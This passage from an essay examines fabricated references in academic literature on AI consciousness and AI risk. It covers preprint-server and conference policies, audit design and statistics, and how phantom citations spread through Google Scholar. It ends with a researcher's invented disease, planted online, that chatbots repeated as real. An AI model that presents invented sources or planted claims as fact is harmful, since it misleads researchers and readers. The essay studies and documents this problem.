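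The resulting *AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 March, allows authors to use language models for translation, copy-editing and some analysis if they disclose it. Authors may also use the models for literature searches if the paper reports original research and the author attests to thorough supervision, such as verifying the sources. They may not submit machine-written text word for word, and they must review any AI-generated content, including checking that the cited sources exist and that the paper describes them accurately. SocArXiv can ban authors for fraud, misrepresentation or repeated violations.

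Authors, however, are responsible for checking their own references. Under the policy, moderators assess a paper's contribution, confirm that the author is a person with a consistent identity, and look for signs of machine writing. The listed procedures don't include looking up references, and SocArXiv intends moderation to take much less effort than peer review. A paper's presence on the server is therefore little assurance that its references are sound.

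Some of the moderators' warning signs are common in speculative papers about machine minds. They include "unsubstantiated grand theories", "fanciful equations", and the merging of several major theories into a new "paradigm" without engaging with any of them. SocArXiv also rejects superficial "proposed framework" papers, whether or not a machine wrote them. An ambitious but serious theory by an unaffiliated author could look similar, which is presumably why authors can appeal and why peer-reviewed work may be exempt. These signs are a good reason to check a paper's references, but not enough to assume that they are false. One paper that SocArXiv received while drafting its policy had citations and quotations that appeared to be real, although its author admitted that AI tools had written almost all of the text.

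The rules probably also sent some papers elsewhere instead of stopping them. Cohen is content for authors to go to aiXiv, a server that accepts work by language models. Future audits of SocArXiv will therefore measure its moderation as well as its authors' habits.

### What philosophy archives and AI safety forums do

The editors of PhilSci-Archive, a preprint server for the philosophy of science, report a sharp increase in junk submissions since language models became easy to use. Since 15 June 2026, the server has accepted work only from academics and graduate students, people who already have papers there, and people whom an existing author endorses. Under its *Archive Policy*, an endorser only looks briefly at the work and confirms that it is relevant to the profession. The restriction should keep out a lot of junk, but academics can still post papers with careless reference lists.

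PhilArchive is a larger archive for all of philosophy. In April 2025, its *Content Policy and Code of Conduct* required "professional quality" and prohibited spam and fraud, but had no rule on AI-written work. Its *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* category listed 16,998 entries that November. Of the first 30, 15 were forthcoming in the journal *AI and Society* and 12 were unpublished manuscripts. Two authors had written 11 of those manuscripts, several of which proposed unified theories of consciousness or intelligence. These 30 entries had not yet been sorted into subtopics, so they don't represent the whole category, and nobody seems to have checked their references. But an auditor who sampled this page could end up reporting mostly on two people, which makes "papers on AI consciousness" a risky phrase in a headline.

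AI safety forums focus on who wrote the prose. LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much of the informal writing on AI risk, requires authors to put machine-written text in labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects a post if an AI detector scores the rest of its text above a set threshold. First-time writers may not use any AI text. The moderators' main reason is that a post should be testimony, meaning that the author holds the beliefs in it and can answer questions about them.

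That rule can miss invented references. LessWrong treats text as human writing if a person wrote the words, even if a language model found the facts and arguments. Someone can therefore ask a chatbot for evidence, describe an invented study in their own words, and publish without a label. One commenter on the policy proposed flagging any fact from a model that nobody had independently verified. This would address the problem more directly, but moderators would have to rely on authors' honesty.

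The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement and carries many posts on AI risk, does not ban machine-written text. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others put their names to low-effort machine-written posts and claimed to have edited them heavily. Since July 2026 the forum has used the detector Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. They also discourage authors from publishing statistics that a model found and nobody checked, but no rule forbids it.

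So the absence of a label on either forum is weak evidence about a post's sources, as it was for the NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list. Forum posts are easier to check, though, because they usually link to their sources, and a comment pointing out a false source appears directly below the post.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has written on AI consciousness, gives another reason to consider who wrote a text. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument that expert authorship is "evidence about evidence". Readers can't check everything, so they use authorship to decide what to read and how far to trust the details. Dale Miller objects in the comments that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence that human authorship adds little. Another commenter replies that published papers vary widely in quality, so the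 author's identity still matters. Eli Alshanetsky argues that without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on pledges and guesswork.

Schwitzgebel's argument works for references only if human authors look up what they cite, and the older research on quotation errors shows that they often misreport it. A confirmed reference is better evidence than a human byline. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* will not consider AI-authored papers and requires authors to disclose any AI-generated content. It would still have to look up its authors' references to know that they were real.

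### Why existing methods would misjudge these subjects

Scholarly indexes cover journal articles and conference papers best. Writing on AI risk relies heavily on company reports, institutes' working papers, blog posts and model cards (developers' published descriptions of their systems). Writing on consciousness relies on books and on chapters in edited collections, and an index may list a chapter only under the book's title.

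Even in surveys about language models, a fairly technical literature, İlter classed 340 of 9,281 references (3.7%) as grey literature. Suppose the share in AI risk reports is 30%, and software can't find a third of those works. An auditor who counted every work the software couldn't find as fabricated would report a fabrication rate of at least 10%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the reported rate would be at least 20 times too high.

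Removing grey literature avoids those false alarms, but it also lets fabricated grey literature go undetected. İlter did not assess whether the works in that category existed, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* excluded non-academic works and untitled references. Both audits would therefore miss an invented report attributed to a real think tank.

Two of that team's other rules could hide false references. When they checked PubMed Central, they excluded references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many real but obscure foreign journals were causing false alarms. An invented venue like the "Harvard AI Journal" would probably fall below that limit. Their software also accepted any title that ended with a shorter real title, so a real work called "Consciousness" could make it accept an invented paper called "Measuring Machine Consciousness".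 These rules are sensible for checking millions of biomedical papers, but they work badly for this subject.

### Designing the missing audit

A useful audit needs a defined population before it needs software. The auditors could take everything from 2025 and 2026 that meets a written definition of AI consciousness or AI risk, and divide it into journal and conference papers, preprints, institutional reports, and forum posts. They should report each group separately, because one overall rate would depend mostly on how many forum posts they included. The work would then go roughly as follows:

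1. Draw works at random within each group, and limit how many can come from one author.
2. Publish the definition of a fabricated reference in advance. The rule that Denny and colleagues use is a good model.
3. Take the references from source files where possible. Record a failed search separately from a search that worked and found nothing.
4. Search library catalogues for books, institutions' own websites and web archives for reports, and the forums themselves for posts, as well as the usual indexes.
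5. Have two people judge every remaining case without seeing each other's verdicts, and ask the authors for a copy of anything still missing.
6. Mix in some invented references, including invented books and reports, and count how many the process catches.
7. Repeat everything on works from before ChatGPT, to find out how many references looked untraceable then.

The sixth step would estimate how many fabricated references the method misses, which the *Lancet* audit did not do. An easier pilot could copy another part of the computing education audit. Denny and colleagues picked out 904 references that appeared to cite venues in their field but that software hadn't linked to a publication. They searched for the titles in Semantic Scholar, found no match for 239, and examined those further. Auditors of the AI consciousness literature could start with references to journals that publish complete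 tables of contents. Their count of fabricated references would be a minimum because it would leave out books and reports.

How many references the full audit needs depends on the expected rate and the precision wanted. If references are independent of one another, the number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points, the auditors need 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.002², or about 4,800 references.

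References in the same paper are not independent, because an author who includes one invented work often includes several. For rare faults in complete reference lists, a simple approximation gives the number by which to multiply the sample:

multiplier ≈ (sum of y²) / (sum of y)

Here y is the number of fabricated references in each affected paper. İlter found four such papers, with counts of 7, 4, 1 and 1, so the multiplier is (49 + 16 + 1 + 1) / 13, or about 5.2. GPTZero's published NeurIPS cases give at least 3.7. Both values are rough, and İlter's depends mostly on one survey. The last column of this table uses İlter's value.

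| Expected rate | Margin of error | Independent references | References needed from complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±0.5 points | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.5% | ±0.2 points | 4,800 | 25,000 |
| 0.14% | ±0.05 points | 21,500 | 111,000 |

Auditors can save much work by checking a few references from each of many papers. If they check k references per paper, the multiplier becomes 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike references in the same paper are. İlter's surveys imply a ρ of about 0.02, and GPTZero's cases imply about 0.07 if NeurIPS papers cite around 39 works each. With ten references per paper, the multiplier falls to between 1.2 and 1.6, and the audit would need roughly 5,700 to 7,800 references from 570 to 780 papers, instead of 25,000. Papers with longer reference lists should have a proportionally higher chance of selection, so that every reference is equally likely to be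 checked. This method gives a worse estimate of how many papers contain at least one fabricated reference, because a check of ten entries will often miss a paper's only false one.

A small audit that finds no fabricated references can't rule out a low rate of fabrication. If the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 600 independent references would contain no fabricated ones about 5% of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of that size therefore only makes rates above about 0.5% unlikely. The Wilson interval, which İlter uses for margins of error, gives a slightly higher limit of 0.64%. A clean sample would be even weaker evidence if the 600 references came from a few long lists. Three of İlter's surveys together contain nearly that many references on average, and three picked at random would all be clean about 77% of the time.

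Comparing these subjects with another field takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, the auditors would need about 4,700 independent references from each field. Comparing AI consciousness with AI risk would also take that many from each.

The project would mainly require people's time. If 30% of 7,000 references were grey literature and each took three minutes to look up, those lookups alone would take 105 hours, compared with about 13 hours at the share İlter found. A small team could manage this.

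The same team could measure how often these authors misreport real sources with far less work. If the error rate were close to the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine, about 220 independent citations would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Each citation would take longer to check, since someone would have to read the source. I'd still start with misreported sources, because they are probably much more common than invented ones in both literatures.

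## Setting rules for preprint servers, conferences and journals

Most venues hold authors responsible for their reference lists. The harder choices are who checks the lists and when, how many bad references trigger action, what the penalty is and how an author can appeal. Checking at submission spares reviewers from reading papers that the venue would reject later. Checking after acceptance covers fewer papers, but rejecting a paper at that stage wastes the reviewers' work. If nobody checks until after publication, other authors may cite the paper before a correction appears.

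### Surveys and position papers on arXiv

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted either kind, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers, including studies of technology's social effects. arXiv may extend it to other fields if similar waves of machine-written submissions appear there.

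arXiv's reason, which HKUST Library quotes, was that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially papers without new research results. arXiv gave no figures to support this. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested it with two methods of detecting machine-written text. Such text was indeed more common in reviews. But arXiv receives so many more ordinary research papers that the number of machine-written ones among them was almost six times as high. On those figures, reviews account for only about one in seven machine-written papers, so the rule leaves most of the problem untouched.

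The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Antoniak estimates that Computers and Society, which holds much of the writing on AI ethics and policy, could lose half its papers. Some authors will wait for peer review and others will post elsewhere, perhaps on SSRN, where the excess rate of unmatched references in August 2025 was about five times arXiv's. Auditors who compare arXiv before and after the rule will have to allow for the missing surveys, because surveys have unusually long reference lists.

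The rule slows down people who produce surveys in bulk, but it gives little direct protection against fabricated references. An estimated 85% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained when journals published the papers, so a survey can pass peer review with invented references.

### The one-year ban

Gault (2026) reports that in January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from someone who has already posted there. Previously, an academic email address was enough.

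In May, Thomas Dietterich, an Oregon State University computer scientist who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the rule aimed most directly at fabricated references. arXiv would ban authors whose submissions contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Dietterich's examples, according to 404 Media, were hallucinated references, a chatbot's remarks to the user left in the text, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. The ban lasts one year, and afterward a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. According to The Next Web, one violation is enough, but a section chair must confirm the evidence and the author can appeal.

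arXiv's policy on AI tools already made every listed author responsible for all of a paper's content, including incorrect references supplied by a model. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had issued penalties before but had only recently standardised them for careless AI use, and was publicising them as a deterrent.

Some coverage made the rule sound much broader than it is. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) lists "errors, mistakes, incorrect references" among the triggers, but those words come from the general policy on authors' responsibility. If they were triggers, a wrong page number from a chatbot could get an author banned for a year. Dietterich's condition is narrower because it requires evidence that nobody checked the AI-generated content.

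arXiv's officials have also described the terms differently. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, gave a milder account in CERN Courier (2026) two months later. Authors can request reinstatement after the year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the ban. It typically lifts that condition after three such papers. Dietterich had described the condition as automatic and did not mention an end to it. Sigurðsson's version is later and more detailed, so it is probably closer to what arXiv does. Tay points out that Dietterich announced the ban in a thread on X instead of on a formal arXiv page. Because the penalty is so severe, authors need one written version of the terms to consult and cite in an appeal.

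arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson says that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions involved. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, but may still suspend that person. Both kinds of case have arisen, including papers by outsiders who named a collaboration as author without telling it.

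The rule's weak point is its standard of proof. A chatbot's leftover remark is hard to explain except as unchecked AI output, but a reference to a non-existent work can have other causes. Even in 2025, the earlier background rate could account for more than half of the conference papers that Xu and colleagues found with an invalid reference. A moderator who took the half-wrong AugMix entry from OpenReview as proof of unchecked AI output would ban people who had copied it from the website that ran their conference's peer review. Several invented entries in one list, or placeholder names such as "Firstname Lastname", are much stronger evidence.

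There is no public count of bans. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying a report in *Nature*, says that arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but not how many. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, as Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). By August 2025, the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points. If 3.6% of September's submissions had a fabricated reference, that would be about 1,450 papers. Assuming four authors per paper, full enforcement would ban roughly 6,000 people a month.

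Nothing suggests that arXiv bans people on that scale, or that its volunteers could handle the appeals if it did. The integrity specialists whom Times Higher Education consulted welcomed the ban because the problem is serious, but had doubts about it because the problem is too big to police. arXiv finds cases through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that, before the ban, moderation stopped only a fraction of fabricated references.

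A ban also doesn't necessarily remove the paper. arXiv treats papers it has announced as part of the permanent record. It may withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, or describe the concern in the comments field on the paper's page. Readers with doubts about a preprint can check that field and see whether a later version changed the references.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone, in every subject, to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Authors can replace a paper freely up to its fifth version and then once a week. Papers count toward the cap of the person who submits them, not those of their co-authors. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, reports from arXiv's FAQ that rejected papers count toward it, but papers withdrawn before announcement do not.

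Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out good practice for using AI. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, and September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. 澎湃新闻 reports that about 300 volunteers moderate the server and that in October they had a queue of nearly 4,000 papers, or about four days' work. Dietterich blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers and so delay everyone else's.

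Most of the pressure probably comes from AI research. Gault writes that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years, but Avasthi gives that figure only for arXiv's artificial intelligence category. Avasthi's version fits the totals better. Dietterich told Nature that computer science makes up about half of arXiv, which would be about 20,000 papers in September 2026. If computer science had grown sixfold to reach that number, all other subjects combined would have grown by less than a fifth over the same two years, but Avasthi says the other categories doubled.

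The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. Submissions had grown much faster over the summer, from around 30,000 a month between March and July, so the cap may have slowed growth, but one month is too short to tell.

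Avasthi mainly objects that the cap fails to stop the people it is meant for. A paper mill can rotate submitters, as the physicist Victor Galitski also warned, while a laboratory that finishes three papers at once or a student posting thesis chapters has to wait. But Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University defends the cap, arguing that two preprints a month is already a lot of work, and few honest authors will often need more. Sigurðsson concedes that the limit delays some good papers.

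The per-person cap is poorly suited to preventing fabricated references. On arXiv, most fabricated references appear in papers that contain only one or two, and they come disproportionately from authors with short publication records. Most of these authors will never reach the cap. The cap is better suited to limiting low-quality AI writing. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that informal evidence suggests a few people produce much of it.

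Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer review company, argues that servers should instead expand what they can check, including references. RefChecker costs four cents per paper, so arXiv could scan a month's submissions for about $1,600. The obstacle is the time people would need to check the flagged references. If each paper cites 40 works and the software wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, moderators would have to look up about 80,000 real references a month. At three minutes each, that would take 4,000 hours, or more than 13 hours per volunteer. A false-flag rate of 0.5% would reduce the work to about 400 hours.

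arXiv could avoid most of that work by sending the flags to the authors first, who can dismiss a false one in a minute or two. It would then need to look only at references that the authors could neither correct nor defend. The technical work would still be considerable. Sigurðsson says that plenty of tools exist, but testing one and building it into arXiv takes a lot of effort, and the tools date quickly as AI improves and authors adapt.

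### Conferences in 2026

ACL, the language processing meeting, took the strictest action of any conference. During peer review for the 2026 conference, reviewers found many references to non-existent works, and the organisers rejected the submissions containing them. The organisers then scanned the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that also cited non-existent works. According to ACL, software identified possible cases and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each one by hand. The organisers withdrew acceptance of all these papers, though some authors had probably made travel plans.

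ACL calls this a "desk rejection", a term that normally means rejection without full review, although these papers had passed full review. An update to the statement adds that, after a meeting with the association's executive, the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Authors could therefore resubmit, but they could not regain their place by deleting the bad entry. The statement does not mention an appeal or a chance for authors to respond before the decision.

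ACL's rule is easier to apply than arXiv's in one respect. It covers invented references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the organisers only had to establish that a work did not exist, not how the reference was produced. But because the rule refers to non-existent literature, it arguably doesn't cover a real title with invented authors, which was the most common kind of fabrication in Denny and colleagues' audit.

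ACL explains that it could use an automated system at the end of the process because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. But a program that runs locally, such as HalluCiteChecker, could have scanned the submissions before review without breaching confidentiality. That would have saved several reviewers from reading each paper with fabricated references, and now a second set of reviewers may have to review the same papers. A second scan of the final version would still be worthwhile, since authors add references during revision.

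ICLR acted earlier in the process, rejecting submissions rather than accepted papers. It has decided to hire GPTZero for future checks, so the conference will pay for work that volunteers had been doing. Using GPTZero also makes human confirmation more important, because its checker wrongly flagged far more real references in an outside test than in the company's own.

NeurIPS faced a harder decision in January 2026, because GPTZero found the fabricated references after authors had presented the papers. The Decoder's *over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top ai conference* reports that both NeurIPS and ICLR regard fabricated references as grounds for rejection or retraction. However, the NeurIPS board responded that the affected papers were not necessarily invalid and that it was monitoring the use of language models. A rule that permits retraction does little to deter fabrication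 if the conference plays down its first large batch of cases.

These rules differ most in what an author stands to lose:

| Venue | What triggers action | Penalty | What the author can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, from May 2026 | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban | Appeal, or request reinstatement after the year |
| ACL 2026 | A confirmed reference to a non-existent work | Loss of the accepted paper's place | Resubmit through the normal process |
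| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed fabricated reference | Rejection of the submission | Submit elsewhere |

Only arXiv's penalty extends to an author's other work. An author whose paper ACL rejected could submit a different one the next day.

### Journals and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

Journals have more opportunities than conferences to catch a false reference, because editors and production staff work on each paper for months, but they are slower to correct one they miss. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article with invented references in August 2025. Arandjelović criticised it in the journal *Bioethics* in March 2026, and the retraction followed in July. The article remained unretracted for 11 months, including four after the criticism was published.

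One editor in the dispute claimed that the automated check used by Wiley, which publishes *Bioethics*, would have caught the references. This is plausible for wholly invented works, since even a simple title search would flag most of them, but someone must then act on the result. Wiley was also one of the five publishers in *Nature*'s sample of publications from 2025, at least 1.6% of which had invalid references. This doesn't refute the claim, because the sample gives no separate rate for Wiley, and Wiley's screening may have improved since then. It does show that large publishers were still letting such references through in the year the article appeared.

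How a journal responds seems to depend on how much of the reference list is false. Tay mentions a Springer Nature article that the publisher retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. Springer Nature also retracted a machine learning book whose references were mostly unverifiable. The dental journal that cited Guillaume Cabanac's phantom *Nature* paper issued a correction. Three cases can't establish a general practice, but the distinction is sensible. If one reference in 40 is false, the authors can remove it and readers can see what changed, but if most are false, a correction would have to replace most of the sources the article relies on.

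Venues should not judge a case by the number of false references alone. If an ethics paper attributes its central objection to a nonexistent article, the authors would have to find someone who has made that objection or present it as their own. They should state in the correction which they did.

The *Lancet* audit found that in most cases publishers had not issued any notice. If publishers delay, others may cite the paper in the meantime. Tay warns that review articles can repeat the claims of one such paper until those claims look like a consensus.

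Checking references before publication therefore takes much less work than correcting them afterwards. The journal's editor spent a few minutes on the query that caught the false reference in Maxim Topaz's commentary. Correcting the same error after publication would have required a complaint, an investigation, a notice and some way to reach everyone who had already read the commentary.

### Whether one bad reference discredits a paper

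The NeurIPS board was right that a false reference need not invalidate a paper's results. ACL, by contrast, holds that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. As a claim about evidence, this is too strong, because nobody has tested whether papers with fabricated references have less reliable results than similar papers without them.

Hullman's criticism in *Machine learning research is not serious research* is mainly about what a conference should do next. Hullman asks whether NeurIPS should retract papers with fabricated references or let authors correct them, and whether it should reject such papers without review in future. A board can think the existing papers are probably sound and still announce a strict rule for the next conference. Announcing the rule first is fairest, because authors would know the penalty before they submitted. NeurIPS left these questions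 open, which gave authors little reason to check their references.

Another argument for strictness, which Dietterich made to Nature, is that authors who don't check something as simple as a reference may not have checked anything else. Moderators can't repeat experiments, so they have to rely on visible signs of care. This justifies a closer look, and perhaps a refusal to post the paper until the authors have answered questions about it. It is a weaker reason to keep out everything else that any of them writes for a year, because the co-author who ran the experiments may have been very careful and never have opened the bibliography.

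A conference with 20,000 submissions relies on volunteer reviewers, and an author who submits an unchecked reference list leaves the checking to them. Rejecting the paper is reasonable even if its results are correct, just as conferences reject papers that exceed the page limit. On this view, the penalty enforces a condition of submission and doesn't imply that the science is wrong or the author dishonest. ACL could have defended its decision on these grounds without calling the authors' conduct a serious breach of ethics.

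### How many references should trigger a penalty

If a venue rejects a paper over a single fabricated reference, even rare mistakes by the checkers matter. Suppose a conference has 5,000 papers that cite 40 works each, roughly the size of NeurIPS 2025, and 150 of the papers (3%) contain fabricated references, distributed as in GPTZero's list, where 22 of 51 papers had one and the rest had two or more. Suppose also that the checkers find all of these but, even after looking by hand, wrongly judge one real reference in 10,000 to be fabricated.

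The checkers then make an average of *m* = 40 × 0.0001, or 0.004, wrong judgments per sound paper. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about *m*, and the chance of at least two is about *m*²/2. The table also shows a second case, in which the checkers count every unresolved reference as fabricated. İlter could judge about 9,000 references and could not resolve four, so *m* is about 0.018 in this case.

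| Rule | Affected papers rejected | Sound papers rejected, 1 error in 10,000 | Sound papers rejected, unresolved entries counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reference | 150 | about 19 | about 85 |
| Two or more | about 85 | fewer than 1 | about 1 |

Under the rule of one, between a ninth and a third of rejected papers would be sound. The second rule would almost eliminate wrongful rejections but would miss 65 papers that contain a fabricated reference. Their authors should still have to correct the entry before publication. A conference could therefore combine the rules by requiring a correction for one confirmed fabrication and rejecting papers with several.

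Assuming that wrong judgments are independent makes the stricter threshold look better than it is, because references that are hard to find tend to occur together. A paper on AI risk may cite six reports from small institutes that have since moved their websites, and one on consciousness may cite several out-of-print books. Two or three wrong judgments in such a paper are much more likely than the calculation implies. A venue that mostly receives work of this kind shouldn't rely on a count until the authors have had a chance to reply.

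Letting authors reply is the easiest way to protect them from a false accusation. Someone wrongly accused of inventing a book can send a photograph of its title page, and someone wrongly accused of inventing a report can usually send the file. A week is long enough for most people, though a conference would have to build it into its schedule. If the authors produce the work, the case is over. If they say they copied the entry from Google Scholar and the phantom record is still there, the reference is still false, but the claim that they used AI carelessly is much weaker. An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision, and the authors need to see which searches failed. arXiv's general rules for rejected papers fall short of this because decisions on appeal are final and come without feedback.

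### Bans, blacklists and work that goes elsewhere

Khalil objects to arXiv's ban because the authors will carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replies that arXiv isn't obliged to host irresponsible work just because it could be published on another site. Both are right, because the ban can make arXiv more reliable even if the literature as a whole contains just as many false references. The overall effect could be negative if banned authors move to servers that check less and readers there don't know why the papers were posted there.

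Severe penalties also deter less than they appear to when detection is rare. Suppose an author who doesn't check references has a 1% chance of receiving arXiv's one-year ban. On average, that author would lose less than four days of access. If a scan instead caught 90% of such authors and returned their papers for a week, they would lose more than six days on average, and an author flagged by mistake would suffer little harm. These numbers are made up, and authors may fear public disgrace more than lost time. Even so, the example suggests that a venue with limited money should spend it on finding more false references before it increases the penalty for them.

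One-strike rules are particularly hard on careful people who make a single mistake. Topaz, a leading investigator of fabricated references, could have lost a year's access over one such reference if that commentary had gone to a server that strictly enforced a ban at submission. A first offence involving a single entry could instead lead to a warning and a correction, with bans for people who repeat it, as at SocArXiv, or who submit a largely invented list.

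Some people have called for venues to share blacklists. A shared list of fabricated references would be fairly harmless but of limited use, since models rarely generate the same fake reference twice. It would mainly help with fake references that people copy from one another, such as the Google Scholar entry with 43 citations.

A shared list of authors would be much more powerful and much more dangerous. It would address Khalil's objection, and Dietterich has said that platforms need to work together. But one venue's mistake would then affect the author at all the others, and an author could be mistaken for someone on the list with the same name. In Sigurðsson's cases, people added authors without their consent, and a malicious submitter could do the same to get a rival on the list. Venues could avoid most of these problems by sharing evidence about papers instead of decisions about authors.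 If arXiv confirmed that a manuscript cited three works that don't exist, it could send those references and a record of the failed searches to a journal considering the same manuscript. The journal could then ask the authors about them before deciding.

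## Keeping fabricated references out of indexes, search tools and training data

Late in 2025, Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, found a reference that listed Williamson as the author of "Education governance and datafication", an article Williamson had never written. According to Science News Explores' *Don’t trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn*, a search turned up several versions, with different co-authors, dates and journals. One version had 42 citations, and the count has since reached at least 77. Tay found the same phantom paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

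Williamson thinks most of the citing papers are poor and probably machine-written, but at least one appeared in a reputable journal. Williamson calls fabricated references "zombie citations", a term Tay uses only for citations of retracted work. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises Williamson's account.

### How a phantom gets a record

A work that nobody wrote can become easier to find over time:

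1. A paper cites it.
2. Google Scholar extracts the reference, can't match it to any document, and creates a citation-only record.
3. The record's details spread to library search systems, reference managers and academic social networks.
4. An author, or an AI tool searching the web, finds the record or a paper that cites the work, and takes it as proof that the work exists.
5. Another paper cites it, and Google Scholar raises the citation count.

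A citation-only record has "CITATION" in front of its title and usually no link. It has no abstract because Google Scholar hasn't found the work itself. Tay explains that such records have a legitimate use, since many real works exist only in print or outside the places that Google Scholar searches. Tay's own blog posts have them because scholars have cited the posts. The label alone therefore doesn't show that a work is fabricated.

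The label can also disappear as the details spread. Tay describes journal platforms that add a library link to every entry in a reference list. The link for a fabricated reference can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue page, where the reader can ask the library to obtain a copy.

It isn't clear how many citations a phantom needs before it gets a record. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates one only after several citations. Zhao and colleagues designed their audit to guard against phantoms indexed only from the paper that first cited them, which suggests that one citation may sometimes be enough. They found that references indexed by Google Scholar only from other papers' citations have increased steeply since 2024. Williamson's phantom has enough citations to pass their audit as a real work. This kind of check becomes less likely to catch a phantom as authors copy it more often.

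In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 on AI in education and related areas. They found 69 with at least one reference they couldn't verify. Some of the missing works still appeared in scholarly search systems because other papers had cited them.

### Copying or reinvention

The 77 authors didn't necessarily copy the reference from one another. A paper summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that Williamson's phantom reference is a predictable product of how language models write. The reference combines real authors, journals and dates with keywords from the field. Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, the usual co-author in the phantom, have published together on related subjects, so a model asked for a source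 on data in education policy could easily produce their names and that title again.

Models repeat the names of invented people. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* covers a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about nonexistent people such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who are named as experts or co-authors in hundreds of separate machine-written documents.

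Someone who copies a reference usually keeps its journal and year, while a model that generates it afresh may give different ones. The many versions of Williamson's phantom reference therefore suggest repeated invention, while the large count for one version suggests copying. But Google Scholar may have merged similar entries into that version, so nobody can tell from the total how common each was. An auditor could estimate this by collecting the reference as printed in all 77 papers and grouping the exact matches.

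The distinction matters for the remedy. Deleting the record would reduce copying but wouldn't stop a model from inventing the same article again.

### What AI search tools retrieve

There is good evidence that fabricated references can mislead search tools while they are answering a question. For example, when Tay asked about Williamson's phantom reference, ChatGPT treated a page citing the work as proof that it existed.

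Jenna DeLuca is scientific integrity officer at the Society for Science, which runs an international science fair for school students. She had disqualified several projects over false references and wanted to see what would happen if students tried to check their sources. She combined details from two real references into a false one and searched for it on Google. The AI summary at the top of the results described it as a real article.

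DeLuca's reference was new, so it had no citation-only record and no citing papers. The tool that wrote the summary probably retrieved the two real works but didn't detect that the reference mixed their details. Cleaning up indexes would help with Tay's case but not with DeLuca's. Both cases are single tests of products that change often, so they show that these failures happen but not how frequently.

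Academic search tools are safer partly because many of them rely on OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which don't appear to create records for unmatched references. But if these indexes match references too loosely, they may link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly add to that paper's citation count.

A paper can have a full record and still be unsound. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* found machine-written papers, many of them on controversial applied topics, listed next to quality-controlled research. A search tool that only checks whether a paper exists will accept these papers, along with any false references they contain.

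### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to test whether false material on the web would reach chatbots. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who look at screens too much. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server.

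The papers contained many clues that they were fake. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to the methods section, the whole paper is made up. Even so, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

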